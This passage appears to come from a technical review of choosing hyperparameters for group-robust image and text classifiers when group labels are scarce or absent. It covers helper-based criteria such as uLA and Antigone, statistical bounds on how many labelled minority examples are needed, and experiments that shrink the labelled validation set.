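Class labels cannot separate the groups within a class, but a second network can if its mistakes depend on the spurious attribute. Suppose that minority groups make up a share $q$ of the data, and that the helper misclassifies a fraction $e_{\min}$ of the minority examples and $e_{\text{maj}}$ of the others. The share of minority examples among its mistakes is then

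$$\frac{q\,e_{\min}}{q\,e_{\min}+(1-q)\,e_{\text{maj}}}.$$

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* works through a case like Waterbirds, where the minority share $q$ is 5% and the helper follows the background 98% of the time. The helper gets 98% of the minority examples and 2% of the others wrong, so 72% of its mistakes are minority examples. That share falls to 32% if the helper follows the background only 90% of the time, and to 34% if it learns to recognise the birds and gets only 20% of the minority examples wrong, with the error on the others still at 2%. A good helper therefore has to misclassify the minority groups and classify the rest correctly. Only about 46% of JTT's error set on Waterbirds came from the two minority groups, well short of the ideal.

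Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, proposed the most developed version of this idea, called uLA. One helper both guides the training of the final network and provides the criterion for selecting it:

1. Train a network on the images alone, using self-supervised learning. The network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture and to tell them apart from other pictures, which requires no class labels.
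2. Freeze this network and fit a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. The combination is the helper.
3. Divide the validation set according to each example's true class and the class that the helper predicts.
4. Train a second network, starting from the self-supervised one, with a loss that corrects for the helper's predictions. After each epoch, compute its accuracy on every part of the divided validation set.
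5. Repeat with other hyperparameters and keep the network with the best validation score.

For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues replaced the self-supervised network with one already pretrained on ImageNet, to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair.

The loss in step 4 relies on a technique called logit adjustment. If $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's raw score for class $y$, and $\hat y_{\text{bias}}(x)$ is the helper's prediction, training uses the probabilities

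$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\bigl(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log \hat p(y\mid \hat y_{\text{bias}}(x))\bigr).$$

The added term estimates how common class $y$ is among training examples that get the same prediction from the helper. If 90% of the photographs that the helper classifies as waterbirds show waterbirds, with $\eta=1$ the term raises the waterbird score by $\log 0.9-\log 0.1\approx 2.2$ relative to the other class on each of them. Because the loss already accounts for what the background suggests, the network has to learn from other differences between the classes. At prediction time, uLA removes the added term and uses only $h_\theta$.

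The selection criterion is the balanced accuracy over all pairs of true class and predicted class. With $K$ classes, there are $K^2$ pairs:

$$\widehat{\text{BalAcc}}(f)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,y'}\frac{1}{|S_{y,y'}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,y'}}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad S_{y,y'}=\{i:\ y_i=y,\ \hat y_{\text{bias}}(x_i)=y'\}.$$

Waterbirds has four sets, one for each combination of true class and the helper's prediction. If the helper classifies by background, the waterbirds it labels as landbirds are the ones on land, and the four sets match the true groups. Each set has equal weight, regardless of its size. Tsirigotis and colleagues found that the lowest accuracy among the sets worked better than the mean when there were few classes, so they used the lowest for Waterbirds and CelebA.

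### What uLA achieved

The table compares uLA with other results that Tsirigotis and colleagues reported or collected. Logit correction, a related method, trains its biased network alongside the main one and needs group labels for selection. The method in the second row is from Bardenhagen and colleagues (2021), who proposed an earlier form of selection with a biased helper.

| Method | Selection | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
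|---|---|---|---|
| uLA | Inferred groups | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Early-stopped helper | Inferred groups | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| ERM, as tuned by Bardenhagen and colleagues | Group labels | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Logit correction | Group labels | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | Group labels (training labels as well) | 91.4% | 88.9% |

On CelebA, uLA is 5.4 points above JTT's original label-tuned result and only 2.4 points below group DRO, although its results vary widely between runs (standard deviation 3.7 points). Its average accuracy there is also high, at 93.9%. On Waterbirds, it does no better than thoroughly tuned ERM and is 5.3 points below group DRO.

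The comparison does not isolate the effect of the criterion, because uLA also differs from the other methods in its pretraining and its loss. An ablation on CIFAR-10 images whose corruptions are tied to the class shows that uLA's accuracy depends on its pretraining. When 1% of the training images broke the link between corruption and class, uLA's group-balanced accuracy (the mean over all groups) was 62.5% with the standard self-supervised method, and 59.7% and 50.1% with two others. Group DRO reached 38.3% and ERM 25.8%.

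The searches behind the benchmark results were fairly broad, with 128 random combinations on Waterbirds and 64 on CelebA. Tsirigotis and colleagues used the criterion to choose the learning rate, the weight decay, the strength and calibration of the logit adjustment, and the length of the helper's training. On both datasets, the selected combination had no weight decay, the strongest adjustment allowed, and the shortest helper training allowed. Better settings may therefore lie outside the ranges they searched.

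### A helper that learns too much

The criterion depends on the helper staying biased. If the helper classified every validation example correctly, the sets for mismatched pairs would be empty, leaving one set per class, and the criterion would reduce to ordinary balanced accuracy over classes. In the invented example, with a helper that classified purely by background, model A would score 79.8%, model B 86.0% and model C 88.8%, so C would rank first. With a perfect helper, A would score 92.1%, B 92.2% and C 90.0%, so C would rank last.

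In practice, the criterion becomes unreliable even before the helper is perfect. Once the helper has fitted the whole training set, its few remaining mistakes on the validation set have more to do with blurred or unusual pictures than with the spurious attribute. Tsirigotis and colleagues explain that the criterion then reduces to accuracy on data like the training set, which is a poor guide to group-balanced accuracy.

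Self-supervised features help because only the linear classifier on top of them learns from class labels, and it has too little capacity to fit every exception. On the corrupted pictures, this classifier recognised the object with 98.9% accuracy on data like the training set but 36.5% on group-balanced data. A linear classifier trained to recognise the corruption reached 82.1% on the balanced data. The features therefore made the spurious attribute easier to predict than the class, as a biased helper requires.

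Tsirigotis and colleagues also measured how well the criterion predicts group-balanced test accuracy on the same dataset. They ran two hyperparameter searches over the same settings, one with a self-supervised helper and one with a helper trained on class labels throughout. For each trial, they compared the best validation score with the test accuracy of the selected model.

| Helper | Correlation with test accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
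|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised features and a linear classifier | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Trained with class labels throughout | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.82 means that the criterion accounts for about two thirds of the variation in test accuracy, compared with a little under half for 0.69. The intervals overlap slightly, and the measurements come from one artificial dataset with ten classes. A criterion can also correlate highly with test accuracy over a whole search mostly because it separates very bad settings from reasonable ones, even if it doesn't rank the best few correctly.

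In the uLA search, the length of the helper's training is a hyperparameter, so different candidates can have different helpers, and each candidate is scored on the groups its own helper infers. A candidate could therefore score well because its helper inferred easy groups rather than because its final network was robust. Using one helper for the whole search would prevent this, but would require another rule for choosing that helper.

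### Choosing the helper itself

Bardenhagen and colleagues kept their helper model biased by stopping its training early, so someone has to choose the stopping epoch, as in JTT's first stage. Their result without group labels was 8.2 points below their own label-tuned ERM on Waterbirds and 1.1 points above it on CelebA.

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) proposed Antigone, a framework that chooses a helper without group labels. Antigone trains many ordinary networks with different learning rates, penalties and numbers of epochs. The validation examples that a network gets right stand for the advantaged groups, and those it gets wrong stand for the disadvantaged groups. Antigone averages the images in each set and chooses as its helper the network for which the two averages are furthest apart. It then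 uses the helper's groups to tune another method, such as JTT.

The rule follows from a simple model of the errors. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the apparently advantaged examples really belong to the disadvantaged group, and a fraction $\beta$ of the apparently disadvantaged ones belong to the advantaged group. If the errors are otherwise random, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the true average images of the two groups, then

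$$\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The true averages don't depend on the helper, so the helper with the fewest total errors produces the greatest distance. Under the same assumptions, two common measures of unfairness shrink by the same factor. The first is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts the positive class, and the second is the same gap among only those who truly belong to that class. Since every model's gaps shrink by the same factor, ranking the models with the inferred groups gives the right order.

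In one CelebA example, blond men made up 4% of the blond faces that the helper classified correctly and 65% of those it got wrong. With these values, $\alpha=0.04$ and $\beta=0.35$, so a gap between blond men and blond women would appear at 61% of its true size.

Real helpers' errors are not random, because some images are harder for them than others. Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no guarantee for the method in practice. The published result on proportional shrinkage also covers gaps between groups, not worst-group accuracy. If a helper makes only a handful of mistakes, the average of those images may be far from the other average by chance.

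Veldanda and colleagues report that JTT tuned with Antigone's groups performed nearly as well as JTT tuned with true groups. They also tested Antigone on GEORGE, a 2020 method that clusters a trained network's features and treats the clusters as groups. When Antigone's groups replaced GEORGE's own clusters in tuning, worst-group accuracy rose by 4.2 points on CelebA and 8.6 on Waterbirds. GEORGE's original results were low, however, at about 53% on CelebA and 76.2% on Waterbirds.

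GramClust, which Roburin, Corbière and colleagues proposed in 2022, also clusters examples. It describes each image by a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. These matrices capture texture better than an object's position or outline, so they suit spurious attributes such as backgrounds. GramClust then trains a robust model using the clusters in place of labelled groups.

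XRM, from Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, trains two helper networks on separate halves of the training set and infers groups from the confident mistakes that each makes on the other's half. Neither network can have memorised the examples it is judged on, because it did not train on them.

EVaLS (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, last revised 2025) infers environments, which are subsets of the data that differ in how strongly the class and the spurious attribute are correlated. It then selects the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment. It doesn't try to recover the groups exactly, and each environment may contain several. A model that relies on the spurious correlation should still do badly in an environment where the correlation is weak or reversed. EVaLS uses worst-environment accuracy to tune a method that retrains the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss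 and low-loss examples, so it needs no group labels for fitting or selection.

### Groups built into the classifier

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, from June 2026, makes the inferred groups part of the model. Its tree-shaped network starts with one output for each class. After a first round of one to three epochs, each class is split into an "easy" branch for the training examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for the rest. In the next round, the network learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and a third round can divide the branches again.

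On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land in the test set. On CelebA, 73% of blond men went to the hard blond branch. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, without group labels in training or selection.

Tuning and early stopping use a criterion called pseudo-worst-group accuracy. Validation examples are grouped by the branch the network predicts for them, and the score is the lowest accuracy among the branches. Even when the tree is deeper, the score uses only the second-round branches, so that each contains enough examples.

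The same score determines the depth of the tree. The tree keeps a further round only if

$$\text{pWGA}_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ p^\star-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

where $p^\star$ is the best score so far and $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of validation examples in the worst branch. If the inequality fails, training stops and the round with the best score becomes the final model. With a best score of 82% and 100 examples in the worst branch, for instance, the score could fall by 7.5 points before the rule stopped the tree from growing. On CelebA, a third round lowered mean worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 82.0%, and the rule chose the second round in four of five runs.

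The paper reports rank correlations between the pseudo-group score and true worst-group accuracy across epochs. A correlation of 1 means that both scores put the epochs in the same order.

| Dataset | Minority group | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | Digits in an unusual colour | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | Birds on the unusual background | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | Benign lesions without a coloured patch | 0.71 |
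| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | The digit 8, made rare in training | 0.43 |

The result in the last row is weak because the first round was not biased enough. Ordinary training already reaches 93.9% on the worst group of this dataset, so the network soon classifies many of the 8s correctly and sends them to the easy branch. The hard branch then represents the minority group less well. The final worst-group accuracy was still 93.7%, but only because the dataset left little to correct.

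The strong correlations also call for some caution because each compares epochs from the same runs. Two scores that both rise during training will correlate even if neither is much help in choosing hyperparameters. The pseudo-group score measures something different from worst-group accuracy. Because the predicted branch determines the predicted class, a branch's accuracy is the share of its examples that truly belong to that class, which is a form of precision. Worst-group accuracy is the share of the worst-performing true group that the model classifies correctly. Yang and colleagues found that the lowest precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises, so the two kinds of score may not match closely on new data.

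### How far the substitutes fall short

The table lists the substitutes for which there is a comparison with label-tuned selection. Where no experiment applied both selection rules to the same method, the last column gives the gap between the substitute and the best method in the same results table that uses group labels only in validation.

| Substitute | What defines the groups | What researchers still fix by hand | Distance from label-tuned results |
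|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | True class | Range of settings to search | 1.8 points over six datasets, 5.0 on CelebA (stopping point only) |
| ClassDiff with BAM | True class | Learning rate, penalty, rule for ignoring unstable epochs | 0.1 on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA, 0.4 on MultiNLI, 0 on CivilComments |
| Early-stopped helper | Mistakes of a briefly trained network | How to stop the helper | 12.0 on Waterbirds, 9.2 on CelebA (different methods) |
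| uLA | True class and helper's prediction | Type of self-supervised training, mean or lowest accuracy over the pairs | 4.4 on Waterbirds, 1.6 on CelebA (different methods) |
| Antigone | Mistakes of the helper with the most distinct average images | Range of helpers to try | Close to label-tuned JTT |
| Tree of easy and hard branches | Branch that the network predicts | Length of the first round, smallest branch size, tolerance for a lower score | 4.1 on Waterbirds, 2.7 on CelebA (different methods) |

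The class-based criteria have the smallest measured losses and need no second network. A developer can compute worst-class accuracy for every candidate with almost no extra computation, so it is a sensible minimum standard for group-free selection. A helper network is worth training mainly where class accuracies don't reveal the failing group, which can happen when the classes are about equal in size. Few published comparisons test that case directly, since Waterbirds and CelebA both have one class much rarer than the other.

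## How many labelled examples a reliable choice needs in theory

The best substitutes for group-labelled selection come within a few points of it, so paying for group labels makes sense only if an affordable number of them would lead to a better choice. The number needed depends mainly on how much the candidate settings differ in worst-group accuracy and how rare the smallest group is.

### The error in a group's accuracy

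A validation set gives only an estimate of a model's accuracy on each group. If the model classifies a fraction $p$ of all such examples correctly, and the set contains $n_g$ of them, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}.$$

The estimate falls within two standard errors of $p$ about 95% of the time. Only examples from the group itself reduce its standard error. If a model is 86% accurate on every group, the standard error is 0.25 points for average accuracy over CelebA's 19,867 validation faces, but 2.6 points for accuracy on the 182 blond men among them. Labelling another 10,000 women would not reduce the standard error for blond men. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only a twentieth of their validation labels, the minority group had seven examples, so a single photograph changed its measured accuracy by 14 points.

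The formula is unreliable for groups this small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests of language models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 examples, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 24 examples right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For 24 correct answers out of 24, the Wilson interval runs from 86% to 100%.

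The rule for growing the tree in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* has the same weakness. The rule tolerates a small drop in score, and the paper calls this margin a Wilson tolerance, but the equation uses the ordinary standard error. If the best score so far were 100%, the tolerance would be zero and any drop would stop the tree from growing.

The formula also requires independent examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that the true standard error can be more than three times what the simple formula gives when a test is made up of clusters of related questions. CelebA contains several photographs of many celebrities, so its 182 photographs of blond men probably provide less information than photographs of 182 different men would.

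### Telling two settings apart

Ranking two settings correctly can take far fewer examples than scoring them accurately. Suppose that settings A and B have true accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ on the group, and that a developer scores each on $n$ separate examples. The gap between them equals two standard errors when

$$n=\frac{4\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5% when tuned on average accuracy and 86.7% when tuned with group labels. That gap is large enough that 24 labelled examples from the worst group are enough to choose between the two settings. Either estimate could easily be off by 14 points or more, but the better setting would still score higher about 98% of the time.

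Distinguishing two settings with accuracies near 86% that differ by 3 points takes about 1,070 examples. The smallest group in each of the Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI validation sets has fewer than that.

These numbers fall if the developer scores both settings on the same examples, as people normally do in model selection. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they give more precision at no extra cost. An example that both settings get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the difference between them. If they disagree on a share $s$ of the group, and $d$ is the gap in accuracy, the required number is

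$$n=\frac{4\,(s-d^2)}{d^2}.$$

Choosing between two settings that differ by 3 points and disagree on 9% of the group takes about 400 examples instead of 1,070. In the best case, the better setting is right on every example where they disagree. Then $s=d$, and the number falls to about 130 for the 3-point gap and 13 for the JTT settings.

Picking the worse of two close settings also lowers accuracy only slightly. The expected loss is the gap between the settings multiplied by the probability of picking the worse one, which falls as the gap grows. With 24 examples and two settings near 86%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, and the expected loss peaks at 1.7 points when the gap is about 7.5 points. With CelebA's 182 blond men and a 3-point gap, a developer would pick the better setting about 80% of the time and lose 0.6 points on average.

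A researcher needs more examples to claim that one method beats another by 3 points. If the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap is statistically significant only about half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 2,100 examples of the group for each method, or fewer with a paired comparison.

### Choosing among many settings

A search compares dozens of settings, so luck inflates the best validation score, just as it can inflate the numerator of the Price of Unawareness. Suppose 50 settings each have a true accuracy of 86% on a group, and their errors are independent. With 24 examples, there is a 74% chance that at least one setting gets every example right. With 133 examples, the number available for waterbirds on land, the best score would average about 92%. Real networks trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the inflation is smaller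 in practice.

An inflated score does no harm to the choice itself as long as the ranking is right. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two problems. They use the term "meta-overfitting" for the difference between the chosen setting's true error and its validation error. Overtuning means that the search has replaced an earlier leading setting with one that has a better validation score but a higher true error:

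$$\text{overtuning}_t=\text{error}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\,\text{error}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

Here $\lambda_t^*$ is the setting with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and the errors are true errors, which researchers estimate on a test set.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed searches from seven published collections, excluding those where tuning had brought almost no improvement. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first or default setting. These searches used ordinary scores such as accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is calculated from far fewer examples, so searches that use it should overtune more often.

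A Hoeffding bound gives a guarantee for a whole search. For one setting and one group, the probability of a large error in the measured accuracy satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\bigl|\widehat{\text{Acc}}_g-\text{Acc}_g\bigr|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n_g\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $M$ settings and $G$ groups, there are $MG$ accuracies to measure. The probability that at least one has a large error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, a step called a union bound. To keep this sum below $\delta$, the smallest group needs

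$$n_{\min}\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2MG/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. Every setting's worst-group accuracy is then within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, so the chosen setting is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one.

Choosing a setting within 10 points of the best of 50, with four groups and 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 examples of the smallest group. Choosing among the 18,000 combinations of settings and epochs that Idrissi and colleagues had for each method on Waterbirds takes about 3,000. The required precision matters much more than the number of candidates, since staying within 5 points instead of 10 would quadruple both figures.

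The bound is very pessimistic because it holds for any accuracies and does not account for the mistakes that models share. With 133 waterbirds on land and 50 settings, it guarantees only that the chosen setting is within 37 points of the best. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) gives a more general bound, taken from earlier work by Tosh and Hsu, that also covers infinite families of models and groups. This bound also depends on the number of examples in each group, but its constants are so large that, for 50 settings and four groups, it allows errors of 100 points until a group has nearly 1,300 examples.

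The Hoeffding calculation also assumes that the validation scores did not influence which settings the search tried. This is true of random search but not of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. A study that Schneider and colleagues review found a larger gap between validation and test scores for Bayesian optimisation than for random search.

### What the examples cost to label

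In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the faces, so finding 24 of them by labelling faces at random takes about 2,700 annotations on average. A 95% chance of finding at least 24 requires about 3,600.

The table extends the calculation to other gaps. The lower number in each range is for the best paired case and the higher one is for separate examples.

| True accuracies of the two settings | Examples of the group needed | Random annotations if the group is 0.9% of the data |
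|---|---|---|
| 62.5% and 86.7% | 13 to 24 | 1,400 to 2,700 |
| 76% and 86% | 36 to 121 | 4,000 to 13,000 |
| 81% and 86% | 76 to 439 | 8,400 to 49,000 |
| 3 points apart, near 86% | 130 to 1,070 | 14,000 to 119,000 |
| 1 point apart, near 86% | 396 to 9,600 | 44,000 to 1.1 million |

Avoiding a very bad setting therefore takes a small fraction of CelebA's validation labels, but reliably distinguishing settings 3 points apart could take six times as many labels as that validation set has.

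Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number of examples from each part of the data, can reduce the number of annotations needed. Developers usually know the classes already, so they can sample blond faces separately. Blond men make up 5.7% of these faces, so finding 24 of them takes about 420 annotations. Another 50 or so annotations of the other faces would cover the remaining two groups. The total is less than a fifth of the 2,700 annotations that random sampling takes. The saving depends on the rare group belonging to a rare class. If both classes are the same size and each contains one equally rare group, sampling by class doesn't reduce the number of annotations.

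Drawing examples from the mistakes of a helper network would find rare groups faster still. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's error set, so finding 24 of them in a pool of mistakes with the same make-up would take about 130 annotations. But the annotator would see only the birds that the helper got wrong. Models similar to the helper would appear worse on the group than they are, which could distort the ranking. Sampling by class avoids this because the examples within each group are still a random selection.

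The paired comparison allows a safer shortcut, which is to annotate groups only for the examples on which two settings disagree. Developers can find these examples without group labels once the pool has class labels, and they are enough to determine which setting does better on any given group. If two settings disagree on 8% of a pool of 2,700 faces, annotating about 220 faces gives the same ranking on blond men as annotating all 2,700. The shortcut saves less work in a large search, because there are many more examples on which at least two settings disagree. It can also fail if the two settings have different worst groups, because comparing them then requires each setting's actual accuracy on its worst group.

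### Active model selection

Active model selection takes this idea further by choosing each example to label according to what the previous labels showed. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, developed a method called CODA for choosing among trained classifiers when nobody has labelled the new data. It works as follows:

1. Add up all the candidates' predicted probabilities for each unlabelled example, and treat the most probable class as a provisional label.
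2. Use the provisional labels to estimate how often each candidate confuses one class with another.
3. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. Ask a person to label the example that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate most.
5. Update the estimates with the true label, and repeat from step 3.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P(k\text{ is best})=\int_0^1 f_k(x)\prod_{l\ne k}F_l(x)\,dx,$$

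where $f_k$ is the probability density of candidate $k$'s accuracy given the evidence so far, and $F_l(x)$ is the probability that candidate $l$'s accuracy is at most $x$. The integral adds up, over every possible accuracy $x$, the chance that candidate $k$ has that accuracy and no other candidate exceeds it.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 selection tasks. On more than half, it found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and on more than 80% it needed fewer than 100. But the labels were class labels, and "best" meant the highest average accuracy, a measure that tends to select biased models. Kay and colleagues leave other measures to future work.

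CODA did badly on CivilComments, one of the 26 tasks. Its cumulative regret, the accuracy lost relative to the best candidate summed over the first 100 labels, was 2.3 times that of random sampling. Kay and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance together with biased candidates. The candidate with the highest average accuracy was right on 98% of the majority class but only 54% of the minority class. A much simpler method, labelling the comments on which the candidates disagreed most, had less than a tenth of the regret of random sampling.

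CODA's provisional labels could also favour less robust candidates if the data contain a spurious correlation. When most candidates rely on the background, their consensus for a waterbird on land will be "landbird", and CODA will start by counting the most robust candidates as wrong. Developers with class labels could use those instead of the consensus and ask annotators only for groups. The method would then have to estimate accuracy for each group, which CODA does not do.

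### Whether to tune for the worst group

When worst-group accuracy is too noisy, selecting models by a steadier measure may give better worst-group accuracy. *Shaky Prepend* advises tuning for the overall loss when data are scarce, based on a simulation of this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues generated data with overlapping groups, in which fitting one group better lowered the overall loss but raised the loss on the smallest group. They tuned four learning algorithms for either the overall loss or the worst-group loss, with 20 runs at each sample size.

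With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group lowered the worst-group loss, though only slightly for the Sleeping Expert algorithm, whose predictions are partly random. With 260 points, this tuning was unreliable, especially for Sleeping Expert. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of the worst-group loss. But the algorithms also had a hundredth of the training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noisy validation scores.

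The problem grows with the number of groups, because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy scores. If 64 groups each have 30 validation examples and a true accuracy of 86%, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 70% on average. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, describe the effect with a simple model. With $K$ classes and $K$ styles, there are $K^2$ groups, and if their accuracies vary independently around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is

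$$\mathbb{E}[\min]\approx\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K^2}.$$

The formula overstates the drop for small numbers of groups. With 64 normally distributed accuracies, it gives 2.9 standard deviations, while the correct figure is about 2.3.

Mussard and colleagues built their datasets by redrawing photographs in visual styles such as clouds or Chinese art. In training, each class appeared mostly in one style, and the validation and test sets were balanced. They propose tuning for the mean accuracy of the three worst groups instead of the accuracy of the single worst. To test this, they trained networks with group subsampling and chose hyperparameters in three ways. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with eight classes and eight styles, averaged over 50 runs.

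| Dataset | Selected by average accuracy | Selected by worst group | Selected by mean of three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | **22.7%** |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | **94.2%** |
| Dogs | 31.2% | **34.9%** | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | **66.9%** |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | **59.1%** |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | **6.6%** |

Choosing settings by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups gives the best result on five of the six datasets, and on average it does 4 points better than choosing by the single worst group. Only the gains on birds and plants exceed two standard errors. On textures, each group has at most about 24 validation images, and worst-group accuracy is close to zero. When many settings score zero, the scores give little basis for choosing among them.

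In this table, selecting by average accuracy does slightly better than selecting by worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues measured losses from selecting by average accuracy, but Mussard and colleagues used balanced validation sets, so a few large groups could not dominate the average. Building such a set requires knowing the groups, so a developer who selects by average accuracy on ordinary data cannot expect the same result.

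With four classes and four styles, each of the three criteria performed best on two of the six datasets. The standard benchmarks have four to sixteen groups, so these experiments give little reason to replace worst-group accuracy on them.

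## What happened when experimenters shrank the labelled validation set

By the estimate in the last section, 13 to 24 examples of the rarest group are enough to tell a good JTT setting from a very bad one. In several papers from 2021 to 2023, experimenters tested how few labels are enough in practice. They discarded most of the group labels in the validation set, ran a method with the rest, and measured worst-group accuracy on the usual test set. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, so the results don't show how many labels a larger pretrained model would need.

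Two methods adjust only the last layer of a trained network and use group labels only for model selection. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic feature reweighting (AFR), and LaBonte and colleagues introduced selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). The table compares them with the methods from earlier sections. Percentages are worst-group test accuracies.

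| Dataset | Group labels | In the smallest group | JTT | SSA | CROIS | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | Class-balanced last-layer retraining 92.6% |
| Waterbirds | 5 or 6 | fewer than 1 on average | – | – | – | AFR near its best, SELF little affected, DFR below ERM |
| Waterbirds | 60 | 7 | 76.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% | – |
| Waterbirds | 119 | 13 | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% | – |
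| Waterbirds | 240 | 27 | 84.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% | – |
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 86.7% | 89.0% | 90.9% | AFR 90.4%, DFR 92.9%, SELF 93.0% |
| CelebA | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | Class-balanced last-layer retraining 73.7% |
| CelebA | 99 | about 1 | – | – | – | SELF little affected |
| CelebA | 993 | 9 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% | – |
| CelebA | 1,987 | 18 | 81.1% | 90.0% | 87.6% | – |
| CelebA | 3,973 | 36 | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% | – |
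| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 81.1% | 89.8% | 88.5% | AFR 82.0%, DFR 88.3%, SELF 83.9% |

Most of the group counts for the reduced sets are what random sampling would give on average. The entries written in words describe results that the experimenters plotted without printing the values. In the two full-size rows, SELF used group labels for only half of the validation set.

### JTT, SSA and CROIS with a twentieth of the labels

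Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on the full validation set and on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of it. On CelebA, accuracy never fell. On Waterbirds, it held up with 119 labelled photographs but dropped by about 11 points with 60. The caption of their table mistakenly attributes this drop to CelebA, but the numbers in the table show it on Waterbirds. Nguyen and colleagues also list it under Waterbirds when they reprint the results.

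Liu and colleagues give no error bars, and luck seems to have affected the results. Waterbirds accuracy was lower with 240 labels than with 119, and the best CelebA result came from the smallest validation set. CelebA accuracy was 81.1% at three sizes, probably because the search selected the same trained model each time. At the smallest size, it apparently selected a different model that happened to do slightly better on the test set.

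The drop on Waterbirds is about what one would expect from so few examples. With seven waterbirds on land, a model can have only eight possible scores on that group. If two settings had true accuracies of 76.0% and 86.7% on this group and their errors were independent, the worse one would score at least as well as the better one on seven photographs 43% of the time. One-twentieth of CelebA's validation set contained only about nine blond men, so precise measurement can't explain JTT's stable result there. The candidates that looked good on those nine may simply have been about equally good.

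SSA and CROIS fit a model to the labelled examples, yet they lost less accuracy than JTT on Waterbirds when labels became scarce. With 60 labels, both still had accuracy above 87%. On both datasets, CROIS did better than SSA with a fifth or a twentieth of the labels and worse with a tenth. Most of these differences are within the variation between CROIS's three runs, which had a standard deviation of about one point.

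CROIS needed changes to work with so few labels. Nguyen and colleagues normally keep half of the labelled examples for model selection, but here they used all of them to refit the last layer, then selected the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on those same examples. To limit overfitting, they searched over stronger penalties. With 60 Waterbirds labels, they selected a weight decay of 10, the strongest value they tried. This is surprising because selecting on training accuracy usually favours weak penalties.

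Using a twentieth of the labels instead of a tenth also lowered CROIS's average accuracy, from 93.0% to 88.7% on Waterbirds and from 91.6% to 87.8% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed.

### How many minority examples the last layer needs

Nguyen and colleagues also found that they could drop nearly all of the labelled examples with little loss in worst-group accuracy, as long as they kept those from the smallest group. They refitted the last layer on 30% of the Waterbirds training set, or 1,439 photographs, of which only 18 showed waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9%. When they cut every group down to the size of the smallest, leaving 72 photographs, it was 87.6%. On CelebA, the same reduction raised it from 88.9% to 89.7%.

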